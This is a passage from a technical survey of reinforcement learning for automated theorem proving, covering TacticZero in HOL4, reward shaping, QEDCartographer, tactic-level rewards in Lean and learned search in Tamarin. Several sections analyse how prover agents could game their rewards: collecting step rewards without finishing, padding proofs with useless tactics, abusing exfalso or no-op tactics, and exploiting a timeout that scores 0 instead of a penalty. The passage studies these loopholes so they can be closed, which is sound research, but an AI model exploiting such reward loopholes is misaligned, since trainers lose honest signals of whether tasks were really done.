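Once the agent has chosen a goal, a second network, V_tactic, scores each of the nine available tactics. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent uses them to sample a tactic.

| Tactic | Arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `irule` | one theorem | Replaces a goal that matches the theorem's conclusion with the theorem's conditions |
| `drule` | one theorem | Uses an assumption to meet a condition of the theorem and adds what follows |
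| `simp` | list of theorems | Simplifies the goal |
| `fs` | list of theorems | Simplifies the assumptions as well as the goal |
| `rw` | list of theorems | Simplifies the goal and breaks it into parts |
| `metis_tac` | list of theorems | Tries to finish the goal with an automatic prover |
| `Induct_on` | one term | Starts an induction |
| `eq_tac` | none | Splits "p if and only if q" into two implications |
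| `strip_tac` | none | Removes the outermost layer of the goal |

V_tactic takes only the goal as input, so when the agent returns to an old fringe, it gives the tactics the same probabilities as on the first visit, including the tactic that led to the dead end. The agent depends on chance to try a different one, as it does after a failed tactic.

This set of tactics is much smaller than TacticToe's, but TacticZero learns without human proofs. A fixed set also keeps learning manageable, since the network has only nine outputs. In most later systems for Lean, a language model writes the whole tactic as text.

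### Choosing arguments one at a time

A list of theorems is harder to choose than a tactic because there are too many possible lists for a network to score them all. TacticZero therefore builds the list one theorem at a time. Choosing five theorems from 1,000 candidates takes five rounds of scoring 1,000 theorems.

They use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network runs repeatedly and passes a vector, its hidden state, from each run to the next. For TacticZero the process works as follows:

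1. The hidden state starts out as a representation of the goal. The chosen tactic takes the place of the "previous argument", since there isn't one yet.
2. The network combines the hidden state with the previous argument and gives every candidate theorem a score.
3. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent draws one theorem.
4. That theorem becomes the previous argument for the next run, together with the updated hidden state.
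5. The process stops when the list reaches a fixed length, for which the talk gives 5 as an example.

The hidden state matters because theorems are often useful only in combination. For example, one of the agent's proofs shows that joining two lists of lists and then flattening the result gives the same list as flattening each one and then joining them. The agent removes two quantifiers, starts an induction on the first list, and closes the base case by giving `rw` theorems about both joining and flattening. The goal contains both operations, so a theorem about only one of them might not be enough. After the network picks a theorem about one operation, it can use the hidden state to raise the probability of picking a theorem about the other.

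The network can't stop early, so the agent's lists will often contain theorems that the tactic doesn't need. Wu and colleagues removed redundant arguments from at least one proof before printing it. The extra theorems may help at the start of training, when the choices are close to random. With 1,000 candidates, a random list of five has about a 0.5% chance of containing a particular theorem, compared with 0.1% for a single pick. As in DeepHOL, padded lists work only with tactics that tolerate irrelevant theorems.

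`Induct_on` uses the same network with a different set of candidates, namely the variables in the goal.

### The whole policy in one formula

The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Wu and colleagues write it as

πθ(a | s) = π(f | s) × π(t | s, g) × ∏ₗ π(cₗ | s, g, t, c₁, …, cₗ₋₁)

Here f is the fringe that the agent chooses in state s, g is the first goal in f, t is the tactic and cₗ is the l-th argument. ∏ₗ is the product of the probabilities of all the arguments, each of which depends on the arguments before it. There is no factor for choosing the goal, because the agent always takes the first one. θ stands for the adjustable parameters of V_goal, V_tactic and the argument network.

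Suppose the agent picks a fringe with probability 0.5, a tactic with probability 0.4, and two arguments with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05. The whole action then has a probability of 0.001.

This form suits REINFORCE well. The update uses the gradient of log πθ(a | s), and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log πθ(a | s) = log π(f | s) + log π(t | s, g) + Σₗ log π(cₗ | s, g, t, c₁, …, cₗ₋₁)

Each network therefore learns from its own part of the sum. The agent needs only the probabilities of the choices it made and of the alternatives to each, so it never has to list all the possible actions, of which there may be trillions.

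But every part of the sum is multiplied by the same return. If the agent picks the right fringe and tactic but supplies useless theorems as arguments, all three networks learn from the poor result. The tactic becomes less likely on that goal even though only the arguments were bad. A useless argument in a successful proof likewise becomes more likely, because TacticZero, unlike DeepHOL, does not prune premises before learning from a proof.

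### What the agent cannot use as an argument

Wu and colleagues require each candidate theorem to come earlier in the library than the theorem the agent is trying to prove, which prevents circular proofs. HOL4's library is divided into theories, each covering a subject such as lists, sets or arithmetic, and a candidate must also belong to a theory that defines something the goal uses.

The second restriction cuts the number of candidates considerably and usually makes sense. One theorem about sets states that a set has a member exactly when it has a member for which some measure M is smallest. The goal contains the arithmetic symbol ≤, so arithmetic theorems were among the candidates. The agent's proof uses one of them, a version of the principle that any non-empty collection of natural numbers has a smallest element. Without an arithmetic symbol in the goal, the agent could not have used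 that theorem, however well its networks were trained.

The limit on terms is stricter. The only tactic that takes a term is `Induct_on`, and its argument must be a variable that already occurs in the goal. The agent can use induction on n, but not on n + 1 or the length of a list.

TacticZero sometimes finds a way around this. One theorem in HOL4's library states that if the elements of two lists match, pair by pair, under some relation R, they still match after dropping the first n elements of each list. The human proof splits into cases on whether n is at most the length of the first list. This required writing the term `n ≤ LENGTH l1`, which doesn't occur in the theorem. TacticZero could not have written that term, but it found a proof by induction on n and then on the first list, both of which are variables in the goal, with simplification proving the rest. Its proof is also much shorter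 than the human one.

That worked because the theorem is about lists and numbers, for which induction on a variable is a natural method. Many proofs need an intermediate statement, which logicians call a cut formula, that appears in neither the goal nor the library. The user proves it first and then uses it to prove the goal. None of the nine tactics lets the agent state one.

Wu and colleagues left the free generation of terms to future work. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Systems for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2023), Wu named cut formulas and efficiency as the two challenges arising from TacticZero and proposed solutions to both.

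## TacticZero: rewards, training and results

Because most of TacticZero's early attempts fail, Wu and colleagues reward single steps as well as finished proofs.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A tactic replaces a goal with new subgoals | 0.1 |
| A tactic closes a goal | 0.2 |
| A tactic fails, runs out of time or changes nothing | −0.1 |
| The agent proves a theorem that it has rarely proved so far | 15 |
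| The agent proves a theorem that it has proved more often than average | 5 |
| The agent uses up its 50 steps without a proof | −5 |

The discount factor γ is 0.99. Rarely proved theorems earn a larger reward, so a single lucky proof of a hard theorem changes the networks' weights about three times as much as a proof of an easy one. This keeps the easy theorems from dominating the training.

An untrained agent would learn very little from the penalty of −5 alone. If every attempt at a theorem fails, every action at a given step has the same return. REINFORCE then makes whichever action the agent chose less likely, and over many attempts these changes cancel out. With the step rewards, a tactic that works earns at least 0.2 more than one that fails, so the agent can learn which tactics apply to which goals before it has proved anything.

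### Can a failed attempt still pay?

A well-known risk of rewarding progress is that the agent collects the rewards and never finishes the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

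Could TacticZero do something similar? The paper does not contain the following calculation. Suppose the agent produces new subgoals at each of its first 49 steps and then runs out of steps. Without discounting, it earns 49 × 0.1 − 5 = −0.1, a small loss. With discounting, the return from the first step is

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁸) − 5 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 3.89 − 3.06 = 0.83

The failed attempt now has a positive return, because the penalty comes last and is discounted by 39%. REINFORCE would make the attempt's first nine actions more likely and the rest less likely.

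This is an upper bound for an attempt that only produces subgoals, and a real attempt would seldom come near it. If six evenly spaced steps out of the 49 fail, the return is negative. The return for a proof is also far higher than 0.83. The risk is therefore greatest on theorems the agent cannot yet prove, where a long run of valid but pointless steps is the best result it can get.

The penalty mostly fixes an earlier problem, that a failed attempt could return almost as much reward as a proof. The slides from the 2020 talk by Wu and colleagues list the same step rewards and 5 for a proof, but no penalty for failure. Under those rules, 50 productive steps without a proof would have returned 3.95.

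Wu and colleagues also give a reason why an agent can't keep collecting these rewards by repeating a tactic. The tactic eventually stops changing the goal, as `strip_tac` does when it has no layers left to remove, and each further use then brings a penalty of 0.1 instead of a reward.

That covers a tactic applied to its own results, but not an agent that goes back to an older fringe and applies the same tactic to the same goal. In the p-and-q example, the agent could return to fringe 1 and close p ⇒ q ⇒ p again, which would add another copy of fringe 2. Wu and colleagues' definition of a step does not exclude such copies, so unless the program checks for them, each would earn 0.2. An agent that did this until its steps ran out would get a return of about 4.6, nearly as much as for proving an easy theorem.

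The step rewards can also favour detours in successful attempts. The shortest proof in the p-and-q example takes three steps, but the search traced earlier took four because the agent also tried induction. The returns are as follows.

| Rewards | Three steps | Four steps, with the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for the proof and nothing else | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| 5 for the proof, plus step rewards | 5.20 | 5.25 |
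| 15 for the proof, plus step rewards | 15.00 | 14.95 |

With only a final reward, discounting favours the shorter search. The step rewards reverse this when the final reward is 5, because the detour earns 0.1 and delays the final reward by one step, which reduces it by only 1%. In general, an extra step that earns 0.1 increases the total return whenever the return still to come is below 10. The detour wouldn't appear in the finished proof, but it would use one of the agent's 50 steps.

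### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Their method assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

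F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with these extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

The proof depends on the terms cancelling along a path. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

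Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, and the states the agent passes through on the way make no difference. The bicycle would gain potential on the half of the circle that leads towards the goal and lose it again on the other half.

Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, but the potential of the last state varies and can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of zero and γ is 0.99, the first is worth 109.9 with shaping and the second 990, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward. Grześ avoids this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, even if it stops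 only because time has run out. TacticZero stops attempts after 50 steps, and Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, likewise warn that cutting attempts off after a fixed number of steps introduces a bias.

TacticZero's step rewards are not potential-based. If they were, and the potential were zero at the end, they would change the returns of the three-step and four-step searches by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so they could not have reversed the order of the two. A failed tactic also leaves the state unchanged, so a potential-based reward for it would be γΦ(s) − Φ(s), or −0.01 × Φ(s). This equals the −0.1 that TacticZero gives only if Φ(s) is 10, and since a tactic can fail in any unfinished state, every unfinished state would need a potential of 10. But then a tactic that produced new subgoals would also earn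 −0.1, whereas TacticZero gives it 0.1.

Using a potential in TacticZero would not have solved REINFORCE's problem early in training. By the same cancellation, the return from step k changes from Gₖ to Gₖ − Φ(sₖ), provided the final potential is zero. Φ(sₖ) depends on the state but not on the action, so it acts as a baseline. It can make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change their average direction. As long as no attempt ends in a proof, the average update is still zero. Any step reward that gives REINFORCE a nonzero average update before the first proof has to change the agent's objective, at least slightly. TacticZero's rewards do this, so the agent also learns to favor valid steps whether or not they help complete a proof.

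Potentials are more useful to methods that learn the value of each state from the value of the next one. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best expected return from each state. For a prover, this is roughly the chance of finishing the proof, which is what the system is trying to learn. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) interpret their rewards for single tactics as an approximation to such a potential.

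In other fields, a rough measure of progress is easier to find. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model split robot tasks into subtasks and write a function that measures progress through them. They used this function as the potential. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order before it heads for the goal, and the potential depends on how many it has collected. Counting works there because the number of flags is fixed. In a proof, a tactic can turn one goal into three, so the number of goals closed is a poor measure of how much work is left.

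### Learning from subgoals without step rewards

*QEDCartographer*, by Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, objects to hand-made step rewards in proof search and describes two ways an agent could exploit them. If the agent is rewarded for simplifying the goal, it may learn to use `exfalso`, a Rocq tactic that replaces the goal with "False", which is as simple as a goal can be but usually impossible to prove. If it is penalized for errors, it may learn to keep calling `simpl`, which never fails and often does nothing.

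TacticZero avoids the second trap by treating a tactic that changes nothing as a failure. It also has no equivalent of `exfalso` among its nine tactics. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues accept that such restrictions can help, but each one also leaves the system unable to prove some theorems.

Their own system, for Rocq, has no step rewards. It learns a value between 0 and 1 for each goal, according to the rule

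V(goal) = the maximum over tactics of γ × (the product of the values of the subgoals)

A tactic that closes the goal leaves no subgoals, and an empty product is 1, so a goal that needs one more step has a value of γ. If γ is 0.9, a goal one step from its proof has a value of 0.9 and a goal five steps away has a value of 0.59. Their product is 0.53, or 0.9⁶, which is also the value of a single goal that needs six steps. The system can therefore learn from each subgoal it proves, even when the proof of the whole theorem fails. Creating extra subgoals only lowers the value, because each one multiplies it by a number below 1.

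With this value function guiding the search, QEDCartographer proved 2,445 theorems from a set of open-source Rocq projects. This is a modest gain over Proverbot9001, an earlier system with the same tactic predictor, which proved 2,259 with the same limit of 512 steps. Unlike TacticZero, QEDCartographer depends on human proofs. A network trained on them suggests the tactics, and the value function starts out from the lengths of human proofs.

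### Replay and training

Successful attempts are rare early in training, and plain REINFORCE discards each attempt after using it once. Wu and colleagues therefore store successful attempts and train on them again later. The networks can then keep learning from a proof the agent found once by luck, even if the agent fails to prove that theorem again for a long time.

Replay doesn't fit REINFORCE perfectly, because the update assumes that the current policy chose the actions. If the agent finds a proof through an action that had a probability of one in a thousand, and the program replays that proof ten times, the networks change as if the agent had succeeded ten times. The usual correction multiplies each update by the actions' probability under the current policy divided by their probability under the old one. Wu and colleagues list "a principled replaying mechanism" among their plans for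 future work. Replaying successes has a similar effect to DeepHOL's training loop.

Training took two weeks. Much of that time went to running real tactics in HOL4. The training set had about 1,070 theorems, and one pass through it can take more than 53,000 tactic calls. With a limit of a tenth of a second per call, the calls alone could take an hour and a half if HOL4 ran them one after another, and the agent needs many passes.

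### Results on unseen theorems

Wu and colleagues used 1,342 theorems from HOL4's library, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They froze the networks after training, so the agent could not learn during testing. It proved 132 of the 268 test theorems, just under half.

TacticZero compares its results with those of the automatic provers E, Vampire and Z3, run through HOL4's hammer. Even with premise selection switched on and their results combined, the three provers proved 112 theorems.

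| Proved by | Test theorems |
|---|---|
| Both TacticZero and the hammers | 61 |
| TacticZero only | 71 |
| The hammers only | 51 |
| Neither | 85 |

The small overlap matters more than TacticZero's lead of 20, because running both would prove 183 theorems, or 68%. TacticZero would therefore be more useful to HOL4 users as an addition to the hammers than as a replacement.

Induction probably accounts for some of the theorems that only TacticZero proved, since automatic provers of the kind it was compared with usually have no rule for induction. One of TacticZero's printed proofs shows that filtering a list by two conditions gives the same result in either order. The agent starts an induction on the list and closes both cases with `rw[]`, without passing it any theorems.

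The comparison doesn't fully separate learning from automatic proving, however. TacticZero calls no external prover, but most of the proofs printed in the paper use `metis_tac`, which runs Metis, HOL4's built-in prover. For example, one theorem states that two lists are equal exactly when their reversals are equal. The agent strips two quantifiers and finds a single premise, that reversing a list twice restores it, which `metis_tac` uses to complete the proof.

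Wu and colleagues chose theorems that were provable with the nine tactics, so 49% is not the share of HOL4's library that TacticZero could prove. The choice is reasonable for a study of how well an agent learns to use those tactics.

In the 2020 talk, only 198 of 444 basic theorems about lists were provable with the tactic set, so this selection would remove more than half of them. An agent that chose at random proved 42 of the 198, and one trained on these theorems for 1,000 rounds proved 149, which is 75% of the provable theorems but only 34% of all 444. If the same proportion of the whole library were provable, a success rate of 49% on provable theorems would correspond to about 22% overall. This is a rough guess, since lists may not be typical. TacticZero's 49% can't be compared with TacticToe's 66%, because TacticToe was tested on a set of theorems without this filter.

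### Testing the learned search

To test the learned search, Wu and colleagues kept the trained networks for tactics and arguments but replaced the choice of fringe with fixed rules, still with 50 steps per theorem. Breadth-first and depth-first search tried either two or three tactics per goal. Some versions used the network's highest-ranked tactics, and others sampled tactics according to the network's probabilities.

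| Search | Tactics per goal | Theorems proved | Average steps | Average proof length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, top-ranked | 2 | 116 | 15.85 | 3.10 |
| Breadth-first, top-ranked | 3 | 92 | 14.79 | 2.36 |
| Breadth-first, random | 2 | 99 | 15.32 | 3.25 |
| Breadth-first, random | 3 | 79 | 17.01 | 2.60 |
| Depth-first, top-ranked | 2 | 86 | 8.04 | 5.86 |
| Depth-first, top-ranked | 3 | 90 | 9.78 | 6.36 |
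| Depth-first, random | 2 | 83 | 8.33 | 6.00 |
| Depth-first, random | 3 | 96 | 9.71 | 6.21 |
| Always the latest fringe | – | 112 | 11.07 | 6.94 |
| Learned (TacticZero) | – | 132 | 11.72 | 5.00 |

Breadth-first search finds short proofs, partly because it cannot reach long ones. With two tactics per goal, the number of attempts doubles at each level, and 50 steps are enough for proofs of at most five tactics. Depth-first search finds proofs quickly, but they are long. Wu and colleagues explain that it can go back only one level when it gets stuck, so it rarely finds shorter proofs that start differently. The learned search is between the two in speed and proof length, and it proved the most theorems.

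TacticZero proved 16 more theorems than the best fixed search, or six percentage points, which is not a large margin for a system trained by trial and error. When Lamont and colleagues retrained the agent with its original encoder, its success rate was about six points lower. They used a different test set, so the drop doesn't directly measure random variation, but it suggests that one training run isn't enough to establish a six-point advantage.

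The comparison may also slightly favour the learned search, because the tactic and argument networks were trained alongside it and so learned to make choices that suited a search able to return to any earlier fringe. Breadth-first search might have done better with networks trained to work with it.

In these tests, Wu and colleagues varied how the agent searches but not its rewards, so the results cannot show whether the 0.1 reward for new subgoals helped, made no difference or encouraged detours. TacticZero's successful searches took 11.72 steps on average and produced proofs averaging 5.00 tactics, so more than half of the steps contributed nothing to the proof. Some of these were failed tactics and some were genuine exploration. To find out whether the agent took any of them just to get the 0.1, someone would have to train a second agent without that reward and count its steps.

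## Step-by-step rewards in Lean and Tamarin

Two studies from 2026 score every step of a proof, but in different ways. Kim and Yun (June 2026) trained language models to write Lean proofs and used Lean's error messages to identify which tactics in a failed proof were sound. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that proves properties of security protocols and is penalized for each step it takes.

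### What Lean reports about a failed proof

TacticZero sends HOL4 one tactic at a time, whereas Kim and Yun's models write a whole proof as text, which Lean then checks. If only a proof that passes gets a reward, a proof with four good tactics and one mistake is treated the same as nonsense.

Besides passing or failing a proof, Lean splits it into tactics, records the goals before and after each one, and attaches every error message to a place in the proof. A tactic without an error is locally sound, meaning Lean could apply it to the goal, even if the rest of the proof never closes the subgoals it leaves. Kim and Yun turn this information into three reward levels.

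| Tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any tactic in a proof that passes | 1 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, at the first error or after it | −0.1 |

So a sound tactic in a failed proof still loses something, but less than a faulty one.

The last row contains a rule called first-error propagation. Lean can continue after an error and may accept some later tactics, but the rule counts them all as failed. Kim and Yun reason that the model wrote these tactics as a continuation of an invalid beginning. The rule is harsh on proofs with separate branches. If a tactic splits the goal in two and the error is in the first half, each tactic in a perfect proof of the second half still gets −0.1. But every continuation after a mistake gets the same reward, so the model can't gain reward from easy tactics there.

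### From tactics to tokens

A language model produces tokens (words or parts of words), so the rewards have to be attached to tokens. The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of REINFORCE. The model writes a group of proofs for the same theorem, and GRPO compares each proof with the group's average. If g is 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for one that fails, every token in the proof receives the advantage

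A_outcome = (g − mean of g) / (standard deviation of g)

The advantage takes the place of the return in REINFORCE. Kim and Yun add a second term, but only at the first token of each tactic:

A_process = (reward of the tactic) − (mean of g)

Training then maximizes the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − β × (distance from the original model)

Here A is the token's total advantage and ρ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping keeps ρ within about 0.8 to 1.28, which limits how much the model gains from changing a token's probability in one update. The last term keeps the model close to its starting point.

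Kim and Yun illustrate the method with a five-tactic proof that fails at the third tactic. The numbers below come from their formulas, assuming the model writes four proofs, as in their training, and exactly one of the other three passes. The mean of g is then 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.5.

| Tactic | Reward | Advantage at its first token | Advantage at its other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
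| 1 and 2 (sound) | −0.05 | −0.5 − 0.30 = −0.80 | −0.50 |
| 3 (error) | −0.1 | −0.5 − 0.35 = −0.85 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 (after the error) | −0.1 | −0.5 − 0.35 = −0.85 | −0.50 |

In the proof that passes, the advantage is 2.25 at the first token of each tactic and 1.50 elsewhere.

The difference between a sound tactic and a faulty one is 0.05, which is small next to the rest of the signal. It matters most when all four proofs fail, because the whole-proof term is then zero for every token and ordinary GRPO gets no signal from the theorem. With the extra term, first tokens receive −0.05 or −0.1, so training can still favor tactics that Lean accepts. Wu and colleagues' bonuses for new subgoals serve the same purpose in TacticZero.

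The first token is usually the start of the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `nlinarith`, so the extra credit trains the choice of tactic and not of its arguments. If the model picks the right tactic but gives it the wrong premises, the extra penalty still falls on the tactic's name.

### Gains and non-gains

Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 theorems, starting from two models with 7 billion parameters. One was STP-Lean, which had already trained partly on practice theorems generated by a model. They tested on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems with 244 in its test half, and on ProofNet, a set of problems drawn from undergraduate textbooks. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts passes. The table includes their ablations, tests that remove or change one part of the method.

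| STP-Lean, 64 attempts | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both (the full method) | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, without first-error propagation | 58.2% | 18.3% |
| Both, without subtracting the mean of g | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% | 18.1% |
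| Both, with credit on all of a tactic's tokens | 57.8% | 18.1% |
| Both, with credit on a tactic's last token | 57.5% | 17.7% |

The full method raised the MiniF2F score by 2.5 points, or about six problems. It did not improve the ProofNet score with 64 attempts, but raised it from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts. The other model, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, improved by less than a point on each benchmark with 64 attempts.

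The most informative version, in the seventh row of the table, gives every tactic in a failed proof the same reward, so it doesn't use Lean's information about which tactics were sound. The model still reached 58.7% on MiniF2F, compared with 57.9% for the whole-proof reward alone. More than half of the gain over ordinary GRPO therefore seems to come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Using Lean's information about soundness added another half point on MiniF2F and about one point on ProofNet. Most of the reported standard deviations are between 0.3 and 0.8 points, so these differences are hard to tell from noise.

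The small group size may also have made the tactic rewards look more useful. If a model can prove a theorem 5% of the time, a group of four proofs contains at least one success only 19% of the time, but a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 32 and rewarded only whole proofs. Its two models gained 1.7 and 1.6 points on MiniF2F from reinforcement learning, measured with 32 attempts. On the same measure, Kim and Yun's full method gained 1.2 points with STP-Lean, and their whole-proof reward gained nothing. Sampling more proofs per theorem might therefore provide part of the benefit of tactic rewards, though it would require more computation.

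These models are small and well below the current frontier, and they did not lead even among models of their size. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists another 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, at 75.6% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts. Unlike Kim and Yun's models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B reasons at length in ordinary language before it writes the proof. Kim and Yun leave open how to design step rewards for such reasoning.

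Ji and colleagues tried a more detailed reward, based on the structure of the proof as Lean parses it, and report no favourable results. Showing the model Lean's error messages and letting it revise its proof worked better. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning gained nothing and the version with error messages gained one point. With a weaker model, the gains were 2.4 and 5.3 points respectively. Some of the difference comes from giving the model a second try, but an error message also contains far more information than a reward of −0.1.

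### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun describe a failed proof that shows a weakness in their reward. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model assumed the equation, wrote out nine special cases with a and b each equal to 0, 1 or 2, and simplified them. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers, which could not work because `omega` cannot reason about an unknown function. The penalty for calling `omega` was 0.1, but the penalty for each special case was only 0.05, even though the special cases had brought the proof no closer to the end.

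Kim and Yun's rewards give a model less incentive to pad its proofs with such steps than TacticZero's, which add 0.1 to the return for every new subgoal. Kim and Yun do not add up rewards along the proof, so another special case does not raise the reward for earlier steps. But at each point the model may still learn to choose a safe step over a risky one. Suppose it can either write a valid but useless tactic, after which the proof will fail, or try a tactic that completes the proof with probability p and otherwise causes an error. The useless tactic earns −0.05, while the risky one earns p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, which is better if p is above 4.5%. The whole-proof reward lowers this threshold further, so the incentive to write useless tactics is limited to theorems that the model can hardly ever prove.

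In one ablation, Kim and Yun raised the penalty for errors to −0.5, which by the same calculation lifts the threshold to 30%. The MiniF2F score stayed at 59.2%, and the ProofNet score fell from 19.0% to 18.6%. Serious stalling would probably have caused a larger drop. However, these scores count only finished proofs, and Kim and Yun did not measure how many useless steps the failed attempts contained.

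Training with tactic rewards alone barely changed the MiniF2F score and lowered the ProofNet score by more than a point, even though each tactic still earned 1 when the whole proof passed. Kim and Yun conclude that tactic rewards need the whole-proof reward as an overall objective. They do not claim that their rewards preserve the best policy, as potential-based shaping would. The same opening tactics can earn 1 or −0.05 depending on how the proof ends, so a tactic's reward does not depend only on the state and action.

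A tactic that changes nothing also counts as sound if Lean reports no error. This would be easy to fix with a standard Lean check that finds tactics with no effect on the goals. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which describes a model trained to shorten Lean proofs, uses this check.

Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds and then set both the whole-proof reward and the tactic rewards to 0. When the model cannot prove a theorem, its best available result is therefore a proof that Lean cannot finish checking, because 0 is better than −0.05 or −0.1. Average proof length stayed stable during training, which is mild evidence that the model did not exploit this, but even a short proof can time out if it contains one slow tactic.

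In Kim and Yun's tests, time limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30 seconds, perhaps because they favoured shorter proofs. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports better results with a longer limit for a different model, which has 8 billion parameters. The model solved 59.8% of MiniF2F problems in one attempt with a limit of 13 seconds, and 62.4% with a limit of 60 seconds.

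### A cost for every step in Tamarin

Tamarin is a tool for analysing security protocols, such as those that phones use to connect to a network. It works mostly automatically, but users can also choose the proof steps by hand. The model of the protocol includes an adversary who can intercept, change and invent messages but cannot break the cryptography.

To prove that a key stays secret, Tamarin assumes that the adversary has learned it and searches for a run of the protocol in which this could happen. It describes the possible runs by a set of constraints, for example that a server set up the key at one time and the adversary knew it at another. Each step applies a rule that makes the constraints more specific, often by splitting them into cases. If every case ends in a contradiction, the key is secret. A set of constraints corresponds to a goal in Lean, and a rule corresponds to a tactic.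 Tamarin lists the rules that apply, so a learned system only has to pick from the list and never has to write an argument.

Tamarin normally follows the rule that its built-in ranking puts first. When this fails, experts write a better ranking for that protocol, which can take months. Cosler and colleagues replaced the fixed choice with a tree search guided by a neural network trained from scratch on each protocol. The network learns from every branch that the search finishes, even if the proof is incomplete. A finished branch is better evidence of progress than a tactic that Lean accepts, because nobody has to prove that branch again.

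The reward for each step is

R = −(1 + βb + αt + τh)

The 1 is a basic cost per step, as in AlphaProof. The other terms are as follows:

- b is larger when the step increases the number of applicable rules, since states with few options tend to be closer to the end.
- t is the time Tamarin needed for the step, scaled so that it is at most 1.
- h is a fixed penalty for a step that timed out at first and succeeded only with a longer limit.

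The weights α, β and τ set the importance of each penalty. Cosler and colleagues list time penalties between 0.1 and 0.3, so path length matters more than speed. If α is 0.3 and the other penalties are zero, a path of four steps, two of them very slow, has a total penalty of 4.6, which is still less than that of a path of five fast steps.

However, the search does not quite minimize the size of the proof, because when a step splits the constraints into cases, the step's value depends only on the worst case. If one case needs two more steps and the other needs six, the search counts six, although the proof will contain all eight. Extra cases barely affect the value if they are short, whereas in QEDCartographer every additional subgoal lowers it.

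### Shorter proofs, with one clear weakness

Cosler and colleagues tested the system on 16 protocol models with 212 properties to prove. The table below adds up their results across the models. For Tamarin's own rankings, it uses whichever of two did better on each model.

| Protocol model | Properties | Tamarin's rankings | Learned search | Experts' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal (messaging) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
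| 5G AKA (phone login) | 13 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| 5G Handover XN | 20 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| SPDM (device security) | 49 | 43 | 37 | 48 |
| WPA2 (Wi-Fi) | 85 | 43 | 73 | 75 |
| All 16 models | 212 | 132 | 175 | 193 |

The learned search proved 43 more properties than Tamarin's own rankings and 18 fewer than the experts' rankings. The experts' result for Signal is surprisingly low because Cosler and colleagues could not reproduce the published proofs, probably due to a difference in Tamarin versions.

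The learned search also found much shorter proofs than Tamarin's rankings did. On WPA2, its proofs averaged 35 steps, compared with 904 for Tamarin's rankings, on properties that both methods proved. The gap with the experts' rankings was smaller, with averages of 52 steps for the learned search and 82 for the experts' rankings on the properties they shared. On 5G AKA, the learned search produced longer proofs than the experts' ranking, 119 steps against 73, and took almost 20 hours, compared with 17 minutes. The length figures make the learned search look somewhat better than it was, since they use its best configuration for each property.

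It is unclear how much of this is due to the reward, because Cosler and colleagues report no ablation of its terms. Tamarin's normal search commits to the top-ranked rule, while theirs compares alternatives, and that alone could shorten proofs. Running the same search without the penalties for branching and time would help separate the causes.

The clear weakness is in proving that something can happen, such as two devices completing the protocol and sharing a key. For this, Tamarin has to find one complete run.

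| Kind of property | Total | Tamarin's rankings | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds in every run | 164 | 105 | 154 |
| Holds in at least one run | 48 | 27 | 21 |

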